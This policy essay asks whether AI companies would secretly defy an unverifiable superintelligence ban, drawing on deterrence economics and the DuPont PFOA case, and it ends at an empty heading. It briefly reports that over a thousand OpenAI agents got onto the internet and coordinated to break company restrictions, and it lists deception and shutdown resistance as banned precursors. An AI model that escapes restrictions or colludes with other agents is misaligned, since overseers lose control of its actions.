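# Whether large AI companies would obey a superintelligence ban that regulators cannot check

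## What a ban on superintelligence would ask of AI companies

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and a growing number of scientists and politicians want the law to forbid them from doing so. Such a law would be hard to enforce because most of the evidence of a violation would be inside the company that committed it.

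A ban is unverifiable if regulators have no reliable way to detect violations. They may still discover some by luck, when an employee talks, a document leaks, or a forbidden system causes an accident that investigators trace to its maker. But regulators who depend on luck cannot tell an obedient company from one that hides its disobedience well. A ban on superintelligence would probably be unverifiable, at least in its first years, so whether companies obeyed it would depend as much on the companies and the people around them as on the state.

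Verification means finding out whether a company has obeyed the ban. Enforcement means prosecuting, fining or closing a company that the state believes has disobeyed. Compliance is the company's own conduct, and it can exist without either, as when a driver stops at a red light on an empty road at night. Economists who study deterrence combine detection and punishment in the expected penalty, which is the probability that the state catches and punishes a violator multiplied by the size of the punishment. If the punishment is the closure of a company worth $500 billion and the chance of it is one in a thousand, the expected penalty is $500 million, which a very large company might treat as a cost of doing business. The severity of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to its deterrent effect unless one also knows the odds of detection.

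### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the best-known call for a ban. The signatories of the short statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI. They wanted a conditional prohibition, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the passage in a draft bill the following March.

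Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have since proposed a permanent one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. When they announced it on September 3, 2026, Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. They unveiled the bill itself on September 23, when it did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some reports say it was introduced on September 3, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, still described the legislation as "forthcoming". An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress,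 and no hearing or vote had been reported by early December. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It is useful here as an example of what such a law might contain.

The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later bill seems to set a higher bar for cognitive performance. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause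 AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the Associated Press and Roll Call also write of AI that "exceeds" human cognition.

It makes a real difference whether a ban covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance or only AI that "exceeds" it. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Under "match or exceed", a prosecutor could have cited Brockman's remark to argue that OpenAI was already selling a banned product. That argument is much weaker under "exceeds", though lawyers would still have plenty of room to dispute what level counts as human performance.

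Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause "advanced" AI, a much broader class. Stan reports that the pause would cover any system trained with 10^25 (ten million billion billion) or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, developers and sellers of such systems would need a charter from the department to operate. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and win final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call.

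Under this timetable, the pause would bind companies before the department meant to supervise them had hired its inspectors. Prosecutors could still bring charges in the meantime, but they would have to find their evidence without the specialists the bill provides for.

Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor the most capable systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities (such as resisting shutdown commands or launching unauthorized cyberattacks), and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. It would also look for what the bill calls precursor characteristics, which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described these characteristics as grounds for a ban in themselves, whereas Stan presents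 self-modification as a warning sign. If Casar's reading is right, the ban might cover systems well short of superintelligence, since models already on the market can deceive people in some circumstances.

A company that violates the prohibition or the pause would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Their summary does not define the phrase, which usually means that the state dissolves a company or revokes its charter. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors would punish attempts to "violate or circumvent" the rules, so an unfinished project could be a crime, as could a scheme to evade the rules while technically complying.

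### What outsiders can and cannot see

Large data centers are hard to hide because satellites can photograph them, they need permits and grid connections, and their owners buy chips by the tens of thousands from a handful of suppliers. A law restricting their construction would therefore be fairly easy to check. On March 25, 2026, Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate that would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to safeguard the public from AI. An inspector could catch most violations of this moratorium with a recent aerial photograph.

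The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act concerns what happens inside the buildings, and a little arithmetic shows how much harder that is to observe. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice. To reach 10^25 operations a company needs

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or roughly 290,000 days of work for a single chip. Ten thousand chips would finish in 29 days. A site with 100,000 chips would finish in about three, and newer chips are faster. Anyone can see that such a site exists and that it draws a great deal of power. But the same machines also answer customers' questions, run experiments and train smaller models that the law allows, and from the road three days of forbidden training look much like three days of ordinary business. The records that would tell them apart (job schedules,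 logs, the code itself) belong to the company or to the cloud provider that rents it the machines.

Progress in algorithms is even harder to track. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and such an idea may take up only a few pages of notes and some changed lines of code. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a system that takes 10^25 operations in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2029. That is an eighth of the threshold, so a regulator who watched only for very large training runs would miss it. The permanent ban is supposed to cover this case because it applies to what a system can do, however little computation it takes, but enforcing it requires someone to measure the system's abilities.

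Anyone can test what a publicly sold model can do, but for an unreleased model, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to test and tell them. The developer may not know what the model can do either. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, even though it had full access to its own machines and good reason to look. A federal inspector would start without that access and would be less familiar with the machines.

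A company could break a ban on capabilities without intending to. An AI developer decides how much computation and what data to use, but learns what the resulting system can do only by testing it afterwards, sometimes months later. A company that sincerely wanted to obey would therefore have to stop some way short of the limit, and honest engineers would disagree about how far short.

Regulators could check more of a ban if they had access to companies' internal material. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025 to set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, the program would have to assess systems that operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and possibly can modify themselves to escape human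 control. LegisTrack reports that developers would have to take part and disclose internal material such as code and training data. Regulators would learn a great deal about the models that companies declare but much less about any undeclared ones, because an inspector cannot tell from one model's files whether another exists.

Regulators could verify some parts of the ban more easily than others, and the difficulty need not be permanent. They could check fairly well whether a company had released a system without approval, because the release would be visible to everyone. It would be harder to check whether the company had carried out a very large training run. Without people or instruments inside the company, they could hardly check at all whether it was privately developing a system with forbidden abilities, which is what the ban is meant to prevent.

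### The companies and their owners

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies also train very capable models, but an American law would have little power over them.

These companies differ in who controls them. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, but special classes of shares give their founders a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. Musk controls xAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but in an October 2025 reorganization its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The original nonprofit, now a foundation, kept control of the business and about 26%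 of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and trustees with no financial stake in the company elect part of its board.

Large AI companies get their money from fairly few sources. Alphabet and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors, and some of the largest of these are also their suppliers. Microsoft has sold OpenAI much of its computing power, while Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic and rent it the computers it uses to train its models. A cloud provider in this position might be the first outsider to notice a forbidden training run, but it would also own part of the company that stood to profit from the run.

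In June 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, through what his office called a $7 trillion fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). For now, the people deciding how to respond to a ban would answer to founders, private investors and, in two cases, bodies with a public mission.

### The responses open to a company

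To obey the Sanders and Casar bill, a company would have to halt any training run above the threshold, wait for the new department to write its rules, and then keep every later system below a limit that nobody can locate exactly. This would be expensive, especially for a company that had already ordered the chips for its next model. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each previously promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind their technology, but it adds that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up the promise.

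A company could also break the law in secret by continuing to train a forbidden system while telling regulators it had stopped. How long it could hide this would depend on how many people had to know.

A less risky course is to follow the wording of the law but defeat its purpose. A company might keep each training run just under 10^25 operations, or choose tests on which its model performs worse than humans. It would then have reports to show an inspector, and might sincerely believe it had done nothing wrong.

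Any company could legally lobby over a ban's definitions, its exemptions and the department's budget, starting well before the ban took effect and continuing afterwards. A company that lobbied successfully might never have to choose between obeying and cheating. The companies' position on regulation is mixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk are among the technology leaders at odds with President Trump over his resistance to government oversight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune. But Casar told reporters that some people in the industry object to a compulsory pause in one country without an international agreement, Roll Call reported.

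Finally, a company could move its most advanced work to a country without a ban. Relocating would take time, because the work needs power stations, tens of thousands of chips and several hundred specialists with families. The sponsors have anticipated this, and their bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence elsewhere. Still, a company could use the threat of leaving as an argument when lobbying at home.

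## The argument that large AI companies would obey

On the most optimistic view, large AI companies would obey a ban even if no inspector could catch them breaking it. Training a frontier model requires many outsiders and hundreds or thousands of employees, each of whom would risk something by taking part in a crime. A company that had fooled the government would still have to fool or recruit these people. Most managers of large companies also take it for granted that they will obey the law, and seldom ask whether they could get away with breaking it.

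Some of the strongest supporters of a ban do not rely on the argument that companies would obey. Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they call for a "trust, but verify" regime and expect unregulated companies to put their own interests ahead of their country's. The argument that companies would obey comes mostly from research on other industries and partly from lawyers.

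*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post by a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, supports part of this argument. The lawyer argues that lawyers at large firms and inside companies often "sit at the chokepoints of real leverage" because they can delay deals, rewrite contracts and demand information that policymakers cannot get, and that the prospect of prison gives people a strong reason to stay well within the law. But the same lawyer expects companies' own counsel to look for ways around a vaguely worded ban, so the post is better evidence that lawyers could stop a violation than that they would.

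### The people a violation would need

The argument from dependence has five steps:

1. A frontier project needs capital, computing power, insurance, audited accounts, skilled staff and the approval of directors.
2. Different people control these things, and a company cannot easily do without any of them.
3. Each of those people would risk money, career or liberty by knowingly helping with a crime.
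4. Most of them would gain too little from the crime to make the risk worthwhile.
5. So at least one of them would probably refuse or talk, and the project would stop even though no inspector had found it.

The third step is fairly strong in theory. Sanders and Casar would apply their penalties to "any person or entity", and under federal law, anyone who knowingly helps commit a federal crime is already guilty of it. A cloud executive who knew what a customer was training might therefore face the same 20 years in prison as the customer. Investors would lose their stake if the state dissolved the company. An insurer could face claims far larger than the premiums it collected, and an auditor who signed misleading accounts could lose the right to practice.

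The fourth step is stronger for some of these people than for others. A founder might hope for enormous wealth and power from superintelligence, whereas an auditor earns much the same fee whether or not the client builds it. Investors are more like the founder. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs leave AI companies little choice but to maximize profits. They were writing about voluntary safety policies, which a company can drop without breaking the law. A criminal ban would change investors' incentives, because shares in a dissolved company are worth nothing, but an investor who thought discovery unlikely might still prefer not to ask whether the company was complying.

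The second step is weaker for Alphabet than for OpenAI or Anthropic. Besides its advertising profits, Alphabet has its own AI chips and cloud business, so it largely avoids two of the six dependencies.

Refusal may also achieve little if whoever refuses is easy to replace. If an insurer declines to renew a policy without saying why, the company just goes to another insurer. A cloud provider with 100,000 suitable chips has few substitutes, so its refusal could delay a project for months. Those who are easy to replace mostly matter if they tell someone what they know.

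### Three licences to operate

The best-known theory of how such pressures combine comes from research on pulp mills. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and conducted about 70 interviews. They asked why mills often limited pollution more than the law required, even though their industry was fiercely competitive and only sometimes profitable. One mill had spent $13 million on an odor control system that no regulation required.

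Their answer was that a company needs three "licences" to stay in business. The legal licence consists of the regulations and permits that bind it. The economic licence consists of the demands of shareholders, institutional investors, suppliers and customers. The social licence is the acceptance of neighbours, activists and the wider public, who cannot revoke a permit but can pressure the officials who can.

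Gunningham and colleagues found that the three licences gain much of their force from one another. When a company violates its permit, activists take the evidence to customers, who may buy elsewhere, and to politicians, who may tighten the rules. Some managers feared prosecution mainly because of the publicity it would bring. When environmentalists at a European port painted a 100-meter slogan on a ship carrying Canadian pulp and lumber, the companies they named faced embarrassment and the threat of a boycott.

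A ban on superintelligence could also strengthen the pressure that employees put on AI companies. An engineer who thinks a project is too dangerous can already resign or complain, and under a ban could also report it as a crime. Some employees already want such a law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, endorsed the bill, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also supported it, speaking for himself. Executives planning to violate the ban in secret would have to hide it from employees like these.

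But pulp mills are unusually hard to hide. On one still night, the smell from an Australian mill brought many complaints, although the nearest house was two kilometers away. Gunningham and colleagues warn that the social licence may be much less demanding when people cannot detect a harm or trace it to a particular company. They add that boycotts work less well when the harm comes from making a product rather than from the product itself. Neighbors could not detect a forbidden system that a company trained secretly and used only internally, and customers would have no product to boycott.

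Later work also suggests some caution about relying on the social licence without the legal one. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, notes that the largest pollution cuts in the three authors' own data, up to 80 or 90% for some discharges, followed regulation, not social pressure. Rorie (2013), in *Testing the Influence of Various "Licenses" in Motivating Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked business people how they would act in invented scenarios and found mixed support for the theory. The pollution figures show that companies respond to law, as the optimists' argument requires, but that law limited something regulators could measure.

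### Obedience as duty and routine

Many executives may never consider cheating, though the argument so far assumes they would cheat if those around them let them. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical companies and found that almost none weighed the gains from a violation against the odds of getting caught. The managers saw no point in debating whether to comply. "The law's a given," said one at a large chemical company. Almost half of those interviewed said they obeyed because it was the right thing to do.

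Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), call one source of this habit implicit general deterrence. A company learns of a new rule and assumes that breaking it carries a penalty, that serious violators stand a fair chance of getting caught, and that obeying is prudent and right. They compare the company to a motorist in a strange city who follows the road signs without first finding out how many police are on duty. If AI executives thought like this, the true odds of detection would matter much less than the first section's arithmetic suggests.

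Large companies also turn laws into routines. After a ban, an AI company's lawyers would probably write a policy, managers would add an approval step for large training runs, and engineers might build the limit into the software that schedules them. The company would then obey by default, even if its employees were not especially virtuous. Anyone who wanted to break the law would have to ask several people to depart from written procedure, and some of them would want to know why.

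Some executives might even welcome a ban. According to Model Republic, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A law that bound every American developer would remove that problem with domestic competitors, though not with foreign ones.

Large AI companies would obey, however, only if each believed that its rivals were obeying. Thornton and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the cheats were caught and punished. *Building Better Compliance* notes that these figures come from his experience, not systematic research, and predicts more resistance where violations are hard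 to detect and obedience is costly. Both conditions would apply to a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI and Google, for example, would each find it hard to tell whether the other was obeying.

Gunningham and colleagues trace the chemical companies' and electroplaters' habits of compliance to years of inspections and penalties, not just the wording of a statute. They doubt that good intentions would have led to much action without that history. A new AI department would have no such record of enforcement. A single disobedient developer might also defeat the purpose of this ban, whereas a river gets cleaner even if only nine mills out of ten obey.

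### The odds that somebody finds out

The argument from dependence owes much of its appeal to the way small probabilities add up. Suppose that investors, insurers, cloud providers, auditors, employees and directors each have a 10% chance of exposing a violation, and that their chances are independent, so that one group's failure to notice makes no difference to the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, or about 53%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

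1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

Six weak safeguards, each with a 10% chance of exposing a violation, would together give almost even odds of exposure. The 10% is an assumption chosen to show the effect. With a 1% chance each, the combined chance would be only about 6%.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption and the view's main weakness. Auditors examine accounts that the company has prepared. Insurers rely heavily on what the company tells them when it applies for cover. Directors get most of their information from executives, and investors get much of theirs from directors and executives. If the executives running a secret project keep it out of all this information, all four groups will probably miss it.

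A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that information about the project escapes the small group that controls it. If none escapes, nobody can expose the violation. If some does, each of the six channels has a 0.1/q chance of acting on it, which keeps each channel's overall chance at 10%. The chance that at least one channel acts is then q × [1 − (1 − 0.1/q)^6].

| Chance that information escapes (q) | Chance that each channel then exposes the violation | Combined chance of exposure |
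|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% | 37% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, six channels are no better than one because they all succeed or fail together, so adding a seventh would not help. The combined chance cannot exceed the chance that information gets out.

The truth probably lies between the top and bottom rows. Employees see some of the work themselves, and a cloud provider can see how many of its chips a customer is using, but not what for. If the other four groups all rely on management's account, they count as one channel. That makes three independent channels, and the combined chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. If exposure always led to closure, the $500 billion company in the earlier example would face an expected penalty of about $135 billion. Even a 10% chance would mean $50 billion. These sums could deter a company that did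 the calculation, but they depend on the 10% chance assumed for each channel, which a determined company would try hard to reduce.

Most of the evidence of a violation would exist even if regulators could not see it. As part of its case for sending in human auditors, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that AI companies already have extensive internal monitoring systems and that most record their employees' screens. If outsiders have no access, the company decides who sees the recordings and how long to keep them.

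### Whether people expect the law to last

The optimistic view also assumes that everyone involved regards the ban as legitimate and lasting. The electroplaters regarded environmental regulation that way. None of those interviewed criticized the need for it, although they complained of its cost. Many large chemical companies changed their practices after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. One manager said the industry had brought regulation on itself. If Congress banned superintelligence after a comparable accident, AI executives might feel much the same.

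If Congress passed the ban by only a few votes and over fierce opposition, companies might expect the next Congress to repeal it. They could obey for the time being but keep their chips and research teams ready, and investors might fund them while they waited. Some might start building superintelligence before any repeal. A president who opposed the ban could decline to prosecute or could pardon those convicted, and an engineer or cloud executive who expected a pardon would have much less reason to refuse to help.

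## The argument that they would break the law in secret

Most of the chemical and electroplating managers whom Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed never considered whether breaking the law would be profitable. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake might well consider it. Pessimists could be right even if only one developer reasons this way, because a single secret superintelligence would defeat the ban.

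### A company that only counts costs

Economists usually analyze such a choice with a model that Gary Becker first published in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Criminals in this model have the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

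For a company that cares only about money and does not mind risk, the model reduces to one comparison. Let G be the gain from breaking the law, L the loss if the state punishes the company, and p the probability that it does. The company obeys if

p × L > G

and otherwise breaks the law. Legislators who cannot raise p can try to raise L, and dissolution raises it about as far as it will go.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and the state has a 10% chance of catching it if it breaks the ban. (The figures here and in the examples that follow are illustrative.) The threat of dissolution then gives the company an expected loss of $100 billion. If it expects to gain $300 billion from building superintelligence in secret, its expected net gain from cheating is $200 billion. To deter it, the chance of detection would have to exceed 30% ($300 billion ÷ $1 trillion).

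That threshold depends on what happens to the money after a conviction. It is 30% if the owners keep the $300 billion even when the state catches them, perhaps because the company has already paid it out. If they lose it along with the company, the threshold falls to 300 ÷ 1,300, or about 23%. But the company's chips and buildings would still exist after it was dissolved, and because the corporate death penalty is undefined, it is unclear who would get them. If shareholders kept the $300 billion and also recovered $200 billion by selling those assets, they would lose only $800 billion, and the threshold would rise to 37.5%.

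If three independent channels each had a 10% chance of exposing the company, the combined chance of exposure would be 27%. That would deter the company if it also stood to lose its gains, but not if its owners could keep them.

A harsher penalty may also be a poor substitute for better detection. According to Becker, people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offenses more than changing the punishment does. If they are right, a small chance of being dissolved would deter a company less than a large chance of a moderate fine with the same expected cost.

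Extreme penalties can also leave offenders with little reason to stop at a small violation. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) points out that if the state cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, the thief might as well take $5,000. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company that let one training run go slightly over the limit during the pause would already face dissolution. It would have little more to lose by carrying on, and a strong reason to hide the first mistake. Prosecutors could reduce this effect by not prosecuting small violations, and judges could still give longer prison terms for worse ones, since the 20-year term is a maximum.

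### Penalties that a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full penalty or damages it owes, so the amount it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. That person will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars' worth of damage. If a superintelligence killed a large number of people, the damages would exceed the value of any company, and the owners of the company responsible would have no financial reason to care about the excess.

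Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, applied the same reasoning to corporate fines and called the result the deterrence trap. Suppose a company with $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of getting caught. Only a fine above $12.5 million would deter it, which is more than it has. Coffee expected such cases to arise because most corporate crimes are easy to conceal. Price-fixing is an exception because it has more witnesses than a crime inside one company. It requires competitors to cooperate, sometimes dozens of them, and any of their employees might talk.

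Dissolving the company does not solve the problem, because its owners lose at most what the company is worth. The owners of a startup worth $50 billion would risk only that much for the same $300 billion gain. If they could keep the gain after being caught, even certain detection would not deter them. If they would lose it, the chance of detection would still have to exceed 300 ÷ 350, or about 86%, to deter them. The threat of dissolution therefore works best on companies that are already very valuable.

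Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily could, that the smaller startups probably could not, and that OpenAI was a doubtful case. Those judgments rest on valuations from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and are now out of date for the leading startups. Trout also pointed out that most of an AI startup's assets are intangible, such as its algorithms and the knowledge of its staff. If the state dissolved the company, the researchers would still know how to build the system. In California, where many of them work, non-compete clauses are void, so they could immediately take that knowledge to another employer.

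Coffee points out that a person who cannot pay a large enough fine can still go to prison, although he argues that the state must punish the company as well as the individuals responsible. An executive might refuse a gamble that looks excellent to shareholders if it carried a 10% chance of 20 years in prison. This is a serious objection to treating the company as a single rational actor. The objection is weaker where the person who decides also owns much of the company, as Musk and Zuckerberg do, because that person would receive a large share of the gains.

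### What DuPont decided in 1984

Outsiders seldom learn how a company weighed profit against the risk of punishment. DuPont, one of the oldest and most respected American chemical companies, is an exception because people living near one of its plants sued it and their lawyers obtained thousands of internal documents. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used those documents to reconstruct the choice as DuPont's executives saw it at the time.

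From 1951 DuPont made Teflon, the non-stick coating, using a chemical called PFOA. Its plant in West Virginia released the chemical into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and by the end of the 1970s the company knew that it does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In 1981, after a supplier reported birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers. Two were born with defects of the eyes or nostrils. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbors.

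In 1984 DuPont quietly sent employees to collect tap water from homes and public fountains in the area, and the samples contained PFOA. That May the heads of nine business units met with scientific and legal staff to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or continue as before. The unit heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to continue as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

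The incinerator would have been cheap. It would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and Shapira and Zingales put the total at $18.8 million in 1984 money. They compare this with the other sums at stake, also converted to their value in 1984:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from making Teflon with PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 nearby residents (a deliberately low estimate) | $369 million |
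| Fines, settlements and medical programs that DuPont eventually paid for | about $100 million |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The incinerator was obviously worth buying for society, but DuPont had to choose between spending $18.8 million for certain and risking a loss of $100 million. Polluting was the better bet for the company as long as it put the chance of detection and punishment below 18.8 ÷ 100, or about 19%. The sanctions look small only because they came so late. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in all, but the largest settlement, of about $670 million, came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments at 9.8% a year, the return on safe government securities in 1984.

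No document records what odds the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that the odds must have been below 19%, because it took four unlikely events to make DuPont pay as much as it did. Through a family connection, farmers whose cattle had died found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realizing the company's servers stored them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to sue for medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the plaintiffs' lawyers spent $70 million of a settlement on a health study of about 65,000 residents, which enabled an independent panel to link PFOA to six diseases. If each event had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

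This last calculation is weaker than the rest. Multiplying the odds of every step makes almost any sequence of events look improbable, and DuPont might have been caught in some other way. The medical study also did more to increase the damages than to expose the pollution. Still, the executives had good reason to think detection unlikely. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies a limited amnesty in 1991, they sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

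DuPont also worked to keep the odds of being caught low. An in-house lawyer held workshops for employees on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." Recipients of a 1994 memo got numbered copies and had to return them for shredding.

*Profiting from Pollution*, which found that 36% of the Clean Air Act violations it examined were profitable even after fines, notes that DuPont's pollution was profitable in expectation but not in the end. But the executives who made the decision largely escaped the consequences. When the press began covering the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on the 1984 board had died or retired, and Shapira and Zingales found no coverage linking the other 10 to PFOA.

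This case differs from a superintelligence ban in two important ways. First, PFOA was legal. The 1976 federal law on toxic chemicals exempted those already in use unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, so DuPont's staff could tell themselves that they were working in a gray area. Employees of an AI company who secretly trained a forbidden system could not tell themselves that. Second, delaying a penalty would help the AI company much less. A secret AI project might succeed or fail within three years, and at a discount rate of 9.8% a year, a three-year delay reduces the present value of a penalty by only about a quarter.

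The behavior of DuPont's staff is more troubling for the optimists. If the argument from dependence is right, someone who knows about a violation should refuse to go along or tell outsiders. DuPont's doctors and lawyers objected, but the business heads overruled them, and the neighbors learned nothing for well over a decade. The lawyer who ran the workshops complained in an email that the company would rather "save some money" than do the right thing, but the email became public only through a lawsuit.

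### The size of the prize and the strength of the winner

DuPont stood to save less than $20 million, whereas superintelligence might be worth more than the company that built it. Suppose that the $1 trillion company expects to gain $3 trillion. By Becker's comparison, its owners would cheat even if they were sure of getting caught, as long as they could keep the gain after a conviction. If they would lose it, the chance of detection would still have to exceed 75% to deter them.

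A company that launched a superintelligent assistant would reveal that it had broken the ban, so secrecy would limit what it could earn. If secrecy cut the gain from $300 billion to $100 billion, a 10% chance of detection would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a company could still sell products made with the system. DuPont never sold PFOA to the public, but used it to make Teflon, which it sold to customers who didn't know how it was made. An AI company could use a forbidden system to write software, design chips or improve its permitted models, and then sell those. It would have to be careful, because rivals and regulators would be suspicious if its products suddenly improved for no visible reason. It might also keep the system in reserve and wait for Congress to repeal the ban.

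Detection does not guarantee punishment. If regulators have a 40% chance of discovering the project and a 50% chance of punishing the company if they do, then p is 20%. A government might hesitate to punish the company because it wants the system for its own armed forces or fears that China will soon have one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The same report, from the summer of 2026, links roughly 40% of the stock market and a record third of American wealth to hopes for AI. Dissolving a leading AI company would hurt millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and Coffee observes that judges are reluctant to impose penalties that fall on the public.

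A government might also be unable to punish the company. The bill's sponsors define superintelligence partly by its ability to overthrow the US government, and a company that controlled such a system might have little to fear from a court. Stigler's rule for rational enforcement is that the chance of punishment should rise with the seriousness of the offense, but here it might fall. The state could shut down an unfinished project and prosecute everyone involved, but a company that had finished might be able to negotiate. Executives who understood this would worry mainly about being caught before completion, which would give them a strong reason to hurry.

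A company working in secret might still fail. It could spend heavily and end up with a system that was only slightly better than the legal ones, or that it could not control. The $300 billion in the example is an expected gain, so it should already account for the chance of failure, but executives who are confident in their own technology may underestimate that chance.

### Whether each company trusts the others to obey

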